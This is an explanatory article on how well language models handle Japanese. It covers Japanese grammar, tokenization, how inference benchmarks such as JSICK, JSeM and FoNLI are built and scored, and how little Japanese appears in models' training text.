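# Do language models handle Japanese as well as English? Evidence from language-specific phenomena

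## What does a model have to know to handle Japanese?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Once trained, it can answer questions, translate and write. For most models, the training text is mainly English, and researchers also run most of their tests in English. Japanese has well over a hundred million speakers and a grammar very different from that of English, so it is a good test of whether ability in English carries over to another language.

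One meaning of "handling Japanese" is solving, in Japanese, a problem first written in English. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, call tests of this ability "language-agnostic" and give as one example a set of grade-school mathematics problems available in English and in translation. A model that scores equally on both versions can evidently extract the quantities from a Japanese sentence, but this is little evidence of how well it handles features specific to Japanese, because all the content was first written in English. Takase and Honda also doubt that such tests are independent of language, pointing to MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions that includes sections on US history and law.

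Handling Japanese can also mean knowing meanings and rules that English lacks or expresses differently, such as a particle that reverses who did what to whom, a verb form that shows respect for an unnamed person, or a word for "only" that requires a negative verb. Equal scores on translated arithmetic problems are little evidence of this knowledge. Factual knowledge about Japan is separate, since a model could in principle answer a quiz question about Japanese culture in English.

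Japanese has more resources than most languages, and the common description of it as not dominant in the training data, as in *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025), holds only relative to English. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages each has. Japanese is one of seven languages in the top class, while 88% of the languages are in the bottom one. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translations available for them. Japanese is among the top 20, and nearly three quarters of the languages score below 10. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language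 Countries* (2025) also lists Japanese as high-resource and puts Korean, Arabic and Hindi a level lower. A failure in Japanese is therefore hard to blame on a worldwide shortage of Japanese text, though a particular model may have seen little of it.

### How Japanese sentences work

A Japanese sentence normally ends in its verb. The phrases before the verb can change places fairly freely because particles, short words placed after nouns, show each noun's role. The particle *ga* marks the subject and *o* marks the object. *Assessing the Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models* (Yanaka and Mineshima, 2021) uses sentences about a rider and a surfer to test whether models attend to particles. In the examples below, hyphens attach particles and endings to the words they follow.

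| Japanese | Word for word | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| *Raidā-ga sāfā-o tasukedashi-ta.* | rider-SUBJECT surfer-OBJECT rescue-PAST | The rider rescued the surfer. |
| *Sāfā-o raidā-ga tasukedashi-ta.* | surfer-OBJECT rider-SUBJECT rescue-PAST | The rider rescued the surfer. |
| *Raidā-o sāfā-ga tasukedashi-ta.* | rider-OBJECT surfer-SUBJECT rescue-PAST | The surfer rescued the rider. |

The first two sentences mean the same thing but order their words differently. Linguists call this reordering scrambling. The last sentence keeps the nouns in the same order as the first but swaps the particles, so the surfer becomes the rescuer. An English reader learns who rescued whom from word order alone, so habits from English are unreliable here.

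In Japanese, a clause that describes a noun comes before it, without a word such as "who" or "that". *Kodomo-ga hashitte-iru neko-o oikake-ta* (child-SUBJECT running cat-OBJECT chase-PAST) means "The child chased the running cat". Its opening words, *kodomo-ga hashitte-iru*, could stand alone as a sentence meaning "The child is running". A reader learns that "running" describes the cat only on reaching *neko*, "cat". A model that interprets a familiar-looking string of words without considering what follows will conclude that the child was running, which is not part of the sentence's meaning.

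Japanese also has no articles and no general plural ending, so it often leaves unmarked what English marks all the time. For *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) had English sentences translated and needed a way to distinguish "a man" from "the man" as subjects. They used *dansei-ga* for "a man" and *dansei-wa* for "the man". The particle *wa* marks the topic, or what the sentence is about. This convention works for simple descriptions of scenes, but *wa* does not mean "the", and the choice between *wa* and *ga* depends on many other things.

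Other particles add a meaning of their own. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) studies focus particles, which relate a phrase to unstated alternatives. *Taro-mo ki-ta* (Taro-also come-PAST) means that Taro came in addition to someone else. English uses "also", "only" and "even" for this, but the Japanese particles attach differently, and some impose conditions on the rest of the sentence.

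Japanese speakers leave out whatever the listener can work out, including subjects and objects. *Kinō tabe-ta* (yesterday eat-PAST) is a complete sentence, although it doesn't specify who ate or what they ate. Depending on the conversation, the subject could be I, you, she or they. A model has to infer the subject when it reads the sentence, and an English translation has to include one. Verb endings sometimes help identify the subject. *J-UNIMORPH* (Matsuzaki, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of Japanese verb forms, labels the ending *-tai* ("want to") as first person and *-tagaru* ("shows signs of wanting to") as third person, so *hashiri-tai* by itself normally means "I want to run".

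Politeness, too, sits largely on the verb. The verb "go" has these forms, among many others:

| Form | Word for word | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|
| *iku* | go | neutral, plain |
| *iki-masu* | go-POLITE | politeness towards the listener |
| *irassharu* | go.RESPECTFUL | respect for the person who goes |
| *ukagau* | go.HUMBLE | humility of the person who goes, usually the speaker |

Japanese marks politeness towards the listener separately from respect for the person under discussion, and a single verb can carry both. *Ashita irasshai-masu* and *ashita ukagai-masu* both consist of "tomorrow" and a polite verb of going or coming, and neither states a subject. In an ordinary conversation with a customer, the sentence with *irasshai-masu* is about the customer or someone else the speaker respects, while the one with *ukagai-masu* is about the speaker. The choice does not depend on rank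 alone. Matsuzaki and colleagues note that an employee talking to a customer uses humble forms even for their own boss's actions, because the boss then counts as part of the speaker's group.

The forms also overlap. *Ukagau* can stand for "go", "come", "ask" or "listen", and *mi-rareru*, from "see", can mean "can see", "is seen" or, respectfully, "sees". The catalogue has an average of 118 forms per verb. A model does not need all of them to hold a conversation, but it must connect the verb's form with who is speaking to whom about whom.

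### Writing, tokens and bytes

Japanese uses three scripts together and puts no spaces between words. In ordinary writing the first rider sentence looks like this:

ライダーがサーファーを助け出した

The words for "rider" (ライダー) and "surfer" (サーファー) are in katakana, which writers use mainly for borrowed words. The particles が (*ga*) and を (*o*) and the verb's ending are in hiragana. Katakana and hiragana both represent sounds. The core of the verb is in kanji, characters of Chinese origin that carry meaning and often have several pronunciations. The character 助 relates to helping, and 出 to going or bringing out.

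A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units from a fixed list, rather than as characters or words. A component called the tokenizer first cuts this line into those units. Spaces mark most word boundaries in English, but Japanese is normally written without them. Some older models therefore ran a dictionary-based word segmenter first, including several that Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) tested. Many newer tokenizers learn the pieces directly from raw text, choosing ones that recur often. A common word may then be one token and a rarer word several, and the tokenizer may not cut between a noun and its particle.

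In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe how they built such a list for the recent Japanese model of the same name. They trained the tokenizer on a mixture of roughly 68% English and code, 18% Japanese, 9% Chinese and 5% Korean, which produced a list of 196,608 tokens. They tried several mixtures and compared how compactly each one encoded the four languages. Because the list has a fixed length, each English word on it leaves one less place for a Japanese word.

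A token list of practical length can't include every rare kanji, so tokenizers usually handle the missing ones with byte fallback. Computers store each character as one or more bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the standard encoding uses three bytes for most Japanese characters. The LLM-jp-4 tokenizer reserves a token for each of the 256 values, so it can spell out any character instead of replacing it with an "unknown" token. However, the model then receives a rare kanji as three or more tokens that mean nothing individually, and it has to learn from examples what the combination stands for.

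### Judging what follows from a sentence

Researchers often use natural language inference (NLI) to test whether a model understands a construction. The model receives a premise containing the construction and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis (*yes*), contradicts it (*no*) or leaves the matter open (*unknown*). Some datasets call these labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. The gold label is the answer the dataset treats as correct. The pairs below come from Mikami and Yanaka's work on focus particles and Mikami and colleagues' work on comparatives.

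| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| *yes* | *Taro-mo repōto-o dashi-ta.* (Taro-also report-OBJECT submit-PAST) "Taro also submitted a report." | *Taro-wa repōto-o dashi-ta.* (Taro-TOPIC report-OBJECT submit-PAST) "Taro submitted a report." |
| *no* | *Taro-shika ko-nakatta.* (Taro-only come-NOT.PAST) "Only Taro came." | *Taro-wa ko-nakatta.* (Taro-TOPIC come-NOT.PAST) "Taro did not come." |
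| *unknown* | *Taro-wa Hanako-yori omoi.* (Taro-TOPIC Hanako-than heavy) "Taro is heavier than Hanako." | *Taro-wa omoi.* (Taro-TOPIC heavy) "Taro is heavy." |

The task is to judge whether the premise establishes that the hypothesis is true or false, regardless of whether it is true in fact. For example, "Taro is heavier than Hanako" doesn't establish whether Taro is heavy, because both may be light.

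The contradiction in this pair depends on the Japanese rule that *shika* requires a negative verb, much like the English "nobody but Taro came". The negative ending combines with *shika* to mean "only", so the sentence means that Taro did come. A reader who misses this sees the same verb in the same negative form in both sentences and concludes that they agree. The English translations are less misleading because "Only Taro came" contains no negative word.

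In all these pairs, the hypothesis repeats most or all of the words of the premise. A model could answer *yes* for that reason alone, a shortcut that researchers call the lexical overlap heuristic. It would then get the report pair right and the other two wrong. Pairs like these are useful because a model that relies on the shortcut answers them differently from one that understands the sentences.

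The correct label for a sentence pair can change when the pair is translated. Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) describe a pair about a person cutting mushrooms. The English plural "mushrooms" means more than one, but the Japanese *kinoko* can mean one or several, so it no longer clearly follows that the person is cutting "some mushrooms", and the annotators disagreed about the answer. Across a dataset of 9,927 translated pairs, grammatical differences of this sort changed the label to *neutral* in 242 cases. A test that kept the English labels would have penalized models for interpreting the Japanese correctly.

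### Minimal pairs and perplexity

*Taro-shika ko-nakatta* and *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* form a minimal pair, which means they differ in only one respect, here the particle. If a model responds differently to them, the particle must be the cause. Longer or more natural sentences differ in many respects, which makes a wrong answer harder to explain.

Minimal pairs can also set a correct sentence against an ungrammatical one. *Taro-dake ki-ta* ("Only Taro came") is fine, because *dake*, another word for "only", goes with an affirmative verb. *Taro-shika ki-ta* is not Japanese. Researchers need not ask the model which it prefers, since they can compute how probable it finds each sentence. The usual measure is perplexity. A model assigns a probability to every token given the tokens before it, and for a text of N tokens

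perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity on that text is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means that the model gave the tokens higher probabilities on average. A model that has learned the rule for *shika* should have higher perplexity on the ungrammatical sentence than on its grammatical partner.

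A correct sentence can still have high perplexity if it contains a rare word or describes an odd situation, so the two sentences have to match in everything except the feature being tested. Perplexity is averaged over tokens, so figures from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable. It also shows only that a model has learned a pattern of form. NLI tests whether the model draws the right conclusion from *shika*.

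### Three kinds of model

Comparisons of English and Japanese ability mostly involve three kinds of model, which differ in when and how much they learned from Japanese text. Developers often state a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so "8B" means eight billion parameters.

Multilingual models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT, learn from text in many languages, with far more English than any other language. A model may be able to use a language without its developer promising that it does so well. Mikami and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 can read and write Japanese but does not officially support it.

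Building a Japanese model from a finished model of this kind is cheaper than starting from scratch. Developers continue the finished model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on a large amount of Japanese text. The best-known examples are the Swallow family of models, from a research group in Tokyo. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) uses versions that start from Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, while *JOR-Bench* (2026) uses versions that start from Qwen3.

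The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on a mixture that includes much Japanese, as Liu and colleagues did for LLM-jp-4. They trained an 8B model and a 32B model on about 12 trillion tokens each of Japanese, English, Chinese, Korean and computer code, with English still the largest part. Unlike the makers of most leading models, they also published the composition of the training text, so outsiders can check what the models could have learned. Swallow and LLM-jp both count as Japanese-specialised models.

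Comparing Llama with Swallow gives better evidence of the effect of Japanese text than comparing Llama with LLM-jp-4. A Llama-based Swallow model has the same architecture and starting point as its Llama parent, so a difference between them most likely comes from the later training, which is mainly on Japanese text. LLM-jp-4 has no such parent. Its data, tokenizer and amount of training all differ from Llama's, so any of these could explain why it does better or worse on some point of Japanese.

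## How is a fair test of Japanese built and scored?

Researchers have three main ways to make a Japanese test: translate an English one, have linguists write problems directly in Japanese, or create many problems by changing the words in a few written by experts. Each method makes some kinds of error more likely. Scoring matters as much, because a model can do well by always giving the most common answer or copying an example from the prompt.

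### Translating an English test

A translated test poses the same problems in both languages, but whether its scores are directly comparable depends on the gold labels. JSICK, the translated sentence pairs in which Yanaka and Mineshima found the mushroom problem, is a careful attempt to deal with this. The translator worked through an alphabetical list of 6,077 English sentences without seeing the labels, so the expected answers could not influence the wording. Bilingual speakers checked the translations. Native Japanese speakers then labelled the pairs afresh, and the majority of three judgements decided each label.

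Vocabulary, like grammar, changed some labels. In one example, the premise is that a person is climbing a rock with a pink rope, and the hypothesis is that one man is climbing the cliff with a rope. Yanaka and Mineshima note that English "man" can refer to people of either sex, so the original label was *entailment*. The natural Japanese translation, *dansei*, means only a male person, so the correct label becomes *neutral*.

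The number of entailment pairs fell by 678, from 2,857 in the English set to 2,179 in the Japanese one. Yanaka and Mineshima attribute only 242 cases to differences between the languages. Some of the remainder probably comes from mistakes in the English labels, which earlier researchers had reported. Some may be ordinary disagreement, since all three annotators gave the same label for only 70% of the pairs. On nearly all the other pairs, two annotators agreed and the third differed, so an answer marked wrong there may still match one native speaker's judgement.

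The choice of labels can change which language a model seems to handle better. Yanaka and Mineshima tested multilingual BERT, a small Google model that predates today's chatbots. It scored 86.6% on the English set. On the Japanese set, it scored slightly lower with the English labels (85.2%) and slightly higher with the new Japanese ones (89.2%). The higher score is not good evidence that the model handles Japanese better than English, because nobody relabelled the English pairs in the same way.

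Machine translation is cheaper but riskier. JSNLI contains more than half a million Japanese pairs that were machine-translated from English and then automatically filtered to remove unnatural sentences. A Japanese model trained on JSNLI scored 94.3% on JSNLI's own test pairs but only 53.8% on JSICK, where answering *neutral* every time would have scored 61.7%. Unnatural translations may be part of the reason, but the two sets also differ in content, with negation in 23.1% of JSICK's test pairs and 1.7% of JSNLI's.

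### Multilingual tests that mostly measure something else

Even a perfectly translated test may measure the wrong ability. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue that the multilingual tests AI developers most often report measure mathematics and factual knowledge far more than language. They examined two of these tests, MT-AIME24 (translated American competition mathematics problems) and INCLUDE (exam-style questions from local sources in many languages).

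They ran both tests on two versions each of three open models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B), one that writes out its reasoning before answering and one that does not. They then correlated the resulting rankings with rankings on English tests and with user ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

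| Test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | English competition mathematics | 0.94 |
| MT-AIME24 | user ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | English knowledge questions | 0.83 |
| INCLUDE | user ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | user ratings | 0.94 |

Six configurations are very few for a correlation, and the two negative figures are hard to distinguish from zero. The other evidence seems stronger. Reasoning versions scored more than 20 percentage points above their counterparts on MT-AIME24, but users often rated them no higher. Models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted one model's errors by hand across 11 languages and found that most of the mathematical errors were faulty logic or arithmetic, while most of the errors on INCLUDE, which uses local material rather than translations,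 were wrong facts. Avoiding translation therefore does not by itself make a benchmark a test of language.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly disagree in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They also compared test scores with human judgements, and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 for science and mathematics tests, including a translated one. The range of models may explain the difference. When a comparison includes both weak and strong models, the strong ones tend to lead at everything, so mathematics scores predict user ratings well. Skorobogat and colleagues chose models of similar strength to remove this effect. Wu and colleagues are also less sceptical about the value of local material. Scores on a set of exam questions written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated equivalents. These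 figures are for Chinese, so they are only indirect evidence about Japanese.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation instead. The model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a second model, the judge, compares the two English versions. This method needs no reference translation, and the judge only needs to read English. The judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a passage passes if it keeps at least 80 points. The correlation of 0.94 comes from round trips through one language at a time, including Japanese.

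Lost in Translation, the benchmark that Skorobogat and colleagues published, is harder. It involves translating 200 texts through chains of four languages. The East Asian chain runs from English through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian and back to English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed on 95% of the texts in this chain. A failure could have arisen at any step, so a low score doesn't show that a model handles Japanese badly. A model could also pass with flawed Japanese, because a text that addresses a customer too casually, for example, might still lead back to acceptable English. The researchers acknowledge this old objection to the method and answer it with a set of deliberately difficult passages, on which the models ranked in much the same order as on the main test. That supports the rankings, but nobody checked the Japanese itself.

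### JSeM: problems written by linguists

A test of particles or honorifics has to start from Japanese. The main source of test problems written this way is JSeM, the Japanese Semantics test suite. Later researchers used it to build their tests of comparatives and focus particles. JSeM is modeled on FraCaS, a set of 346 English inference problems that a team of linguists wrote in the 1990s. Each FraCaS problem covers one phenomenon, such as plurals, tense or comparison, in plain sentences that require as little world knowledge as possible.

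In *A Methodology for Constructing Inference Problem Sets Based on Formal Semantic Studies*, Kawazoe, Tanaka and colleagues (2015) decided against simply translating FraCaS. They call plain translation extremely dangerous because a sentence and its translation may involve different phenomena. For example, the English sentence "John tried to cut a tomato, but there were no tomatoes to cut" sounds odd. Japanese has two natural ways to translate "tried to cut". With *kirō-to kokoromita*, the sentence is as odd as in English, but with *kirō-to shita*, it is fine. A translator who chose the second would therefore change the inference problem, even though the Japanese was good.

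For this reason, each JSeM problem with an English counterpart has separate entries for whether it is a translation and whether it shows the same phenomenon. In the first public version, 553 of the 788 problems were translations that showed, or might show, the same phenomenon, 71 were translations that showed a different one, and 164 were not translations. The mismatches include problems with *jibun* ("self"), which translates "himself" but follows different rules. Other parts of the suite cover phenomena that FraCaS lacks, including some found only in Japanese.

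Three linguists and a graduate student trained in linguistics wrote the problems. Each problem had one writer, and a colleague then solved it without seeing the answer. The colleague also checked that the sentences were natural and had no unintended second reading, and that only the intended phenomenon affected the answer.

Focus particles needed extra care, as Kawazoe, Tanaka and colleagues (2016) describe in a Japanese paper whose title means roughly "An inference test set expressing the meaning of function words". "Only John met Taro" excludes other people, but which people depends on the conversation. One JSeM problem settles this with an additional premise:

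| | Japanese | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | *Tarō-ga Jon-to Biru-ni ai-ni ki-ta.* | Taro came to see John and Bill. |
| Premise 2 | *Jon-dake-ga Tarō-ni at-ta.* | Only John met Taro. |
| Hypothesis | *Biru-wa Tarō-ni at-ta.* | Bill met Taro. |
| Label | *no* | |

The first premise makes Bill one of the people under discussion, so the second one rules Bill out.

Some knowledge of Japanese doesn't fit this format. A speaker can naturally say *udon-shika tabe-nakatta kara* ("because I ate nothing but udon") to explain a lack of vitamins. The version with *dake*, *udon-dake tabe-ta kara* ("because I ate only udon"), sounds odd in the same sentence. The two expressions are appropriate in different contexts, but the same conclusions follow from both. Kawazoe and colleagues were still looking for a way to include such facts.

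JSeM was designed for checking theories and rule-based systems, and three of its features cause trouble when researchers use it to score language models. Mikami and Yanaka point out that it usually has only one problem for each pattern of inference. If a model fails on "Taro also submitted a report", researchers can't tell whether *mo* ("also") or something else in the sentence caused the error. Only experts judged the answers, and ordinary speakers may not share their intuitions. The labels are also unbalanced, with about 75% of the focus-particle problems labelled *yes*. Kawazoe and colleagues listed label balance as an open problem in 2016, when the focus-particle section had 385 problems. It later grew to 813.

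### Templates and generated variants

One remedy is to turn an expert's problem into a template. "Taro is heavier than Hanako" becomes "X is more A than Y", and a program fills the gaps with names and adjectives. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) give the main argument for this method in *Jamp*, a set of problems about time. When annotators write every sentence by hand, their habits determine which words and inferences appear, whereas a template lets researchers control both. Jamp's templates also come from JSeM problems.

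People still need to check the words that fill the templates. For their test of comparatives, Mikami and colleagues generated 4,304 problems, about 60 from each template. They excluded adjectives such as "wet" because "wetter" can imply "wet", while "heavier" does not imply "heavy", and this difference could change the correct label. For templates with several gaps, they used GPT-4o to suggest combinations of words and removed absurd ones, such as drinking an expensive backpack. In problems about eating apples, they kept the number below five.

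Mikami and Yanaka used a looser method for FoNLI, their set of focus-particle problems. They started with the 669 usable JSeM problems, of which 508 were labelled *yes*, 72 *no* and 89 *unknown*. To get more *no* problems, they took hypotheses that followed from their premises and made affirmative ones negative and negative ones affirmative. To get more *unknown* problems, they narrowed the description in the hypothesis. For example, "Even freshmen are attending" does not imply that even freshmen in the faculty of literature are attending. They also added problems about inferences that JSeM lacked, which brought the total to 1,041 base problems. GPT-5.1 then rewrote the content words of each one to produce 4 variants of every *yes* problem, 7 of every *no* problem and 15 of every *unknown* problem.

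Three native speakers without training in linguistics judged two variants of each base problem. If their majority answer matched the intended label for both variants, the researchers kept the whole family (the base problem and all its variants). If it matched for only one, they inspected the family themselves, and if it matched for neither, they dropped it. This check cut the set from 7,763 problems to 5,737, removing a third of the *unknown* problems and a fifth of the *yes* problems. Without it, about a quarter of the test problems would have been unnatural or had a doubtful answer.

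Templates and variants make a test larger without adding as much evidence as the totals suggest. The 4,304 comparative problems come from roughly 70 templates, and a model that misunderstands one template may get all 60 of its problems wrong. The results show how a model handles those 70 patterns with many different words, but they are weak evidence of how it handles longer or less tidy Japanese. FoNLI's use of GPT-5.1 to write variants is also a small concern. Mikami and Yanaka avoided testing GPT-5.1 itself, but they did test its close relative GPT-5.2, and such sentences may be more familiar to it than to other models.

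### When one label dominates

If most problems in a test have the same answer, a model can score well without understanding them. On the 669 usable focus-particle problems in JSeM, a model that always answers *yes* is right 76% of the time, and one that always answers *unknown* is right 13% of the time. The gap between their scores doesn't reflect a difference in ability, because neither model uses the particles.

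*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in the first Swallow models, which were trained from Llama 2 and tested during training on five Japanese inference sets, including Jamp, JSeM and JSICK. On three of the five, the 7B Swallow model gave the same label for more than 95% of the problems. As training continued, its most frequent label sometimes changed, and on two sets the score then moved by about 40 points. Other models with 7 or 13 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Fujii and colleagues concluded that the scores would be misleading and left the whole inference task out of their evaluation.

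Those were small models from 2023, and newer ones are less likely to answer so uniformly. The problem remains, though, and readers still need to know how common each label is before interpreting any inference score. On the comparatives set, always answering *yes* scores 59%, a figure Mikami and colleagues report beside the models' results. On FoNLI, where the labels are more evenly mixed, the equivalent figure is 40%.

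Macro-F1 can also expose a model's habit of giving almost every problem the same label. It is calculated by scoring each label separately, based on how many of the model's answers with that label are correct and how many of the problems with that label it finds, and then averaging those scores with equal weight. Yanaka and Mineshima trained a model on JSICK with the premises removed, to see whether the hypotheses alone gave the answers away. Its accuracy was 62.9%, but its macro-F1 was only 25.7%, because it had apparently answered *neutral* almost every time. This meant that the hypotheses alone were of little help, as a fair test requires.

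### Does the score depend on the prompt?

The wording of the instruction that accompanies each problem affects a language model's answer, so model A may beat model B with one instruction and lose to it with another. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, therefore call comparisons based on a single instruction unfair. They paired five English tasks with Japanese tasks that other researchers had built from scratch by similar methods. For each pair, they wrote 8 to 18 English instructions and translated them into Japanese by hand. They also proposed a "Sharpe score", named after a measure of investment performance, which penalizes models whose results vary a lot between instructions.

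Mikami and colleagues used a simpler check for comparatives. They tested nine prompts and reported the average and the standard deviation, which measures how far the results typically lie from the average. The problems stay the same across prompts, so any variation comes from the instruction. If two models differ by less than their results vary between prompts, the test gives little reason to prefer one of them.

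How the answer is read can matter even more. A model may reply with a full sentence when the test requires a single digit. Sakai and colleagues found that one Japanese evaluation suite counted an unreadable answer as wrong, while another assigned it an arbitrary label. They also tried restricting the model's output to the expected format. On a five-choice test of everyday knowledge in Japanese, an early LLM-jp model scored 78% when it answered freely and 20%, about the level of guessing, under the restriction. Its developers had trained it on some tasks from the same family of tests, so even the 78% is a doubtful measure of knowledge. An ELYZA model, which is Llama 2 with further training on Japanese, rose from 36% to 48% under the restriction.

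Label names are a smaller part of the same problem. JSeM uses *yes*, *no* and *unknown*, while most English inference sets use *entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*. A model that has seen many English sets may handle the technical terms better, or it may treat *no* as an ordinary reply to a question. Mikami and Yanaka ran every FoNLI problem with both sets of names and kept the sentences and task the same, so any difference between the runs would come from the names. They report only the average, which limits the influence of either set but does not show how much the names mattered.

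### Changed words and worked examples

Changing the content words helps show whether a model's errors come from the inference pattern or from particular words. If a model solves "Taro also submitted a report" but fails on a variant with another person and another object, it can probably handle the pattern, and the particular words are causing the error. If it fails on all the variants in the same way, the pattern is the more likely cause. JSeM alone could not separate these two causes. The comparison works only if each variant has the same answer, which is why the human checks matter.

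Researchers can also put solved examples in the prompt, which may help a model understand the task but may also give the answer away. In one of Mikami and colleagues' experiments on comparatives, the model saw one example from the same template as the test problem. Mikami and Yanaka also showed one example, a variant of the same base problem as the test problem. In both cases the example and the test problem had the same gold label, so a model could score 100% by ignoring the sentences and repeating the example's label. An improvement may therefore come from learning the pattern, from copying, or from both.

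To separate copying from understanding, Mikami and colleagues also gave models examples that closely resembled the problem but had a different label. Suppose the problem is whether "Taro is heavier than Hanako" establishes that Taro is heavy. The answer is *unknown*. If the example adds the premise that Hanako is heavy, its answer becomes *yes*, because Taro is heavier than someone who is heavy. A model that copies the example's label will always be wrong, while a model that understands the comparison should do about as well as it did without the example, or better.

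A lower score in this setting does not quite prove copying, since a similar but different example might confuse a model in some other way. The evidence is stronger if the wrong answers match the example's label. Mikami and Yanaka also tested models on FoNLI with three examples, one for each label, all using the same particle as the problem and placed in random order. A model that copied the label of one at random would be right about a third of the time. This setting removes most of the benefit of copying, but it also gives the model more to read and compare, so it is not simply a fairer version of the one-example test.

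### Average Pairwise Agreement

Accuracy does not show whether a model treats variants of a problem alike. Mikami and Yanaka therefore introduced Average Pairwise Agreement (APA). For each base problem, they take the original and all its variants, form every possible pair, and calculate the share of pairs in which the model gave the same answer to both. APA is the average of these shares over all base problems. For a base problem with n versions, of which the model labels a as *yes*, b as *no* and c as *unknown*, the share is

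[a(a − 1) + b(b − 1) + c(c − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Five versions form ten pairs. If the model answers *yes, yes, yes, yes, no*, the four *yes* answers form six agreeing pairs, and the other four pairs disagree. A single different answer therefore lowers the share of agreeing pairs from 1 to 6/10, or 0.6.

| Answers to five versions | Agreeing pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| five *yes* | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
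| four *yes*, one *no* | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| three *yes*, two *no* | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| two *yes*, two *no*, one *unknown* | 2 of 10 | 0.2 |

With three labels and five versions, the share cannot fall below 0.2, and a model that guessed at random would average about 0.33. An APA of 0.5 is therefore only about 0.17 above random guessing.

The calculation does not use the gold label. If the correct answer to all five versions is *no* and the model answers *yes* each time, the share is still 1.0. This is deliberate, since APA measures consistency, but a model can therefore get a high value either by understanding the problems or by giving the same answer regardless of the problem. On FoNLI, Llama 3.1 8B had an APA of 0.916 and an accuracy of 0.522, mainly because it answered *yes* to most problems.

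Accuracy and APA together show whether a model's errors depend on the choice of words. Two models could both be right on 80% of a test in which every base problem has five versions. If one gets four versions of every problem right, its APA is 0.6, and its errors depend on which nouns and verbs are used. The other might get every version of most problems right and give the same wrong answer to every version of the rest, for an APA of 1.0. That model has failed to learn some of the inferences, and changing the nouns and verbs would not help.

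## How much of the gap comes from the small share of Japanese in training?

Models are trained on very little Japanese. This is the most obvious explanation for their weakness in the language, but the evidence for it is good for some abilities and poor for others. More Japanese text in training is clearly associated with better knowledge about Japan and better translation into Japanese. Skill at arithmetic and programming seems to depend much more on training in general, most of which is in English. The evidence is not enough to calculate what percentage of the whole gap comes from the small share of Japanese, partly because many developers do not publish how much Japanese they use in training.

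### How much Japanese do models read?

Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, collected training figures for 35 models from technical reports and model cards, and estimated some that they could not find. They put Japanese at about 0.1% of the training text for both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and English at 89.7% and 95% respectively. Both models are old, but their figures matter for the comparisons below because several Swallow models were built on them.

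The table gives amounts in billions of tokens. SB Intuitions trained Sarashina2, a Japanese model, from scratch. The LLM-jp-4 row covers pretraining only, and its figures are calculated from the size and sampling weight that Liu and colleagues published for each text source.

| Model | All text | English | Japanese | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2,000 | 1,794 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 | 15,000 | 14,250 | 15 | 0.1% |
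| Swallow (from Llama 2) | 2,100 | 1,794 | 102 | 5% |
| Swallow (from Llama 3) | 15,100 | 14,250 | 115 | 0.8% |
| Sarashina2 | 2,100 | 840 | 1,050 | 50% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 10,500 | about 7,500 | about 1,600 | 15% |

The same share of Japanese can mean very different amounts. Llama 3 was trained on about seven times as much Japanese as Llama 2 because it was trained on more text overall. These amounts are rough. If Llama 3's true share were 0.5%, it would have been trained on 75 billion tokens of Japanese instead of 15 billion. Token counts are also hard to compare between models because each tokenizer splits Japanese into pieces of different sizes.

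For some models, the share of Japanese in the training data can't even be estimated. Saito and colleagues estimated that half of the training text for Alibaba's Qwen2 was English, but they had no basis for estimating the Japanese share. For Command-R, a multilingual model from Cohere, they had no figures at all. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), who tested open models from Alibaba, Cohere, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam in *DEPART*, write that current releases also do not disclose the proportions of their training data.

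LLM-jp-4 is an exception, and its published data show why it is hard to raise the Japanese share. Liu and colleagues gathered Japanese text as broadly as they could and got about 645 billion tokens, compared with more than 17 trillion of English. With every source weighted equally, the mixture would have been 91.1% English and 3.5% Japanese. They therefore sampled the two largest collections of Japanese web pages at four times the basic rate and all other Japanese sources at eight times, and left out the English web pages that scored lowest for educational value. The resulting mixture was about 16% Japanese in the first phase of pretraining and 14% in the second.

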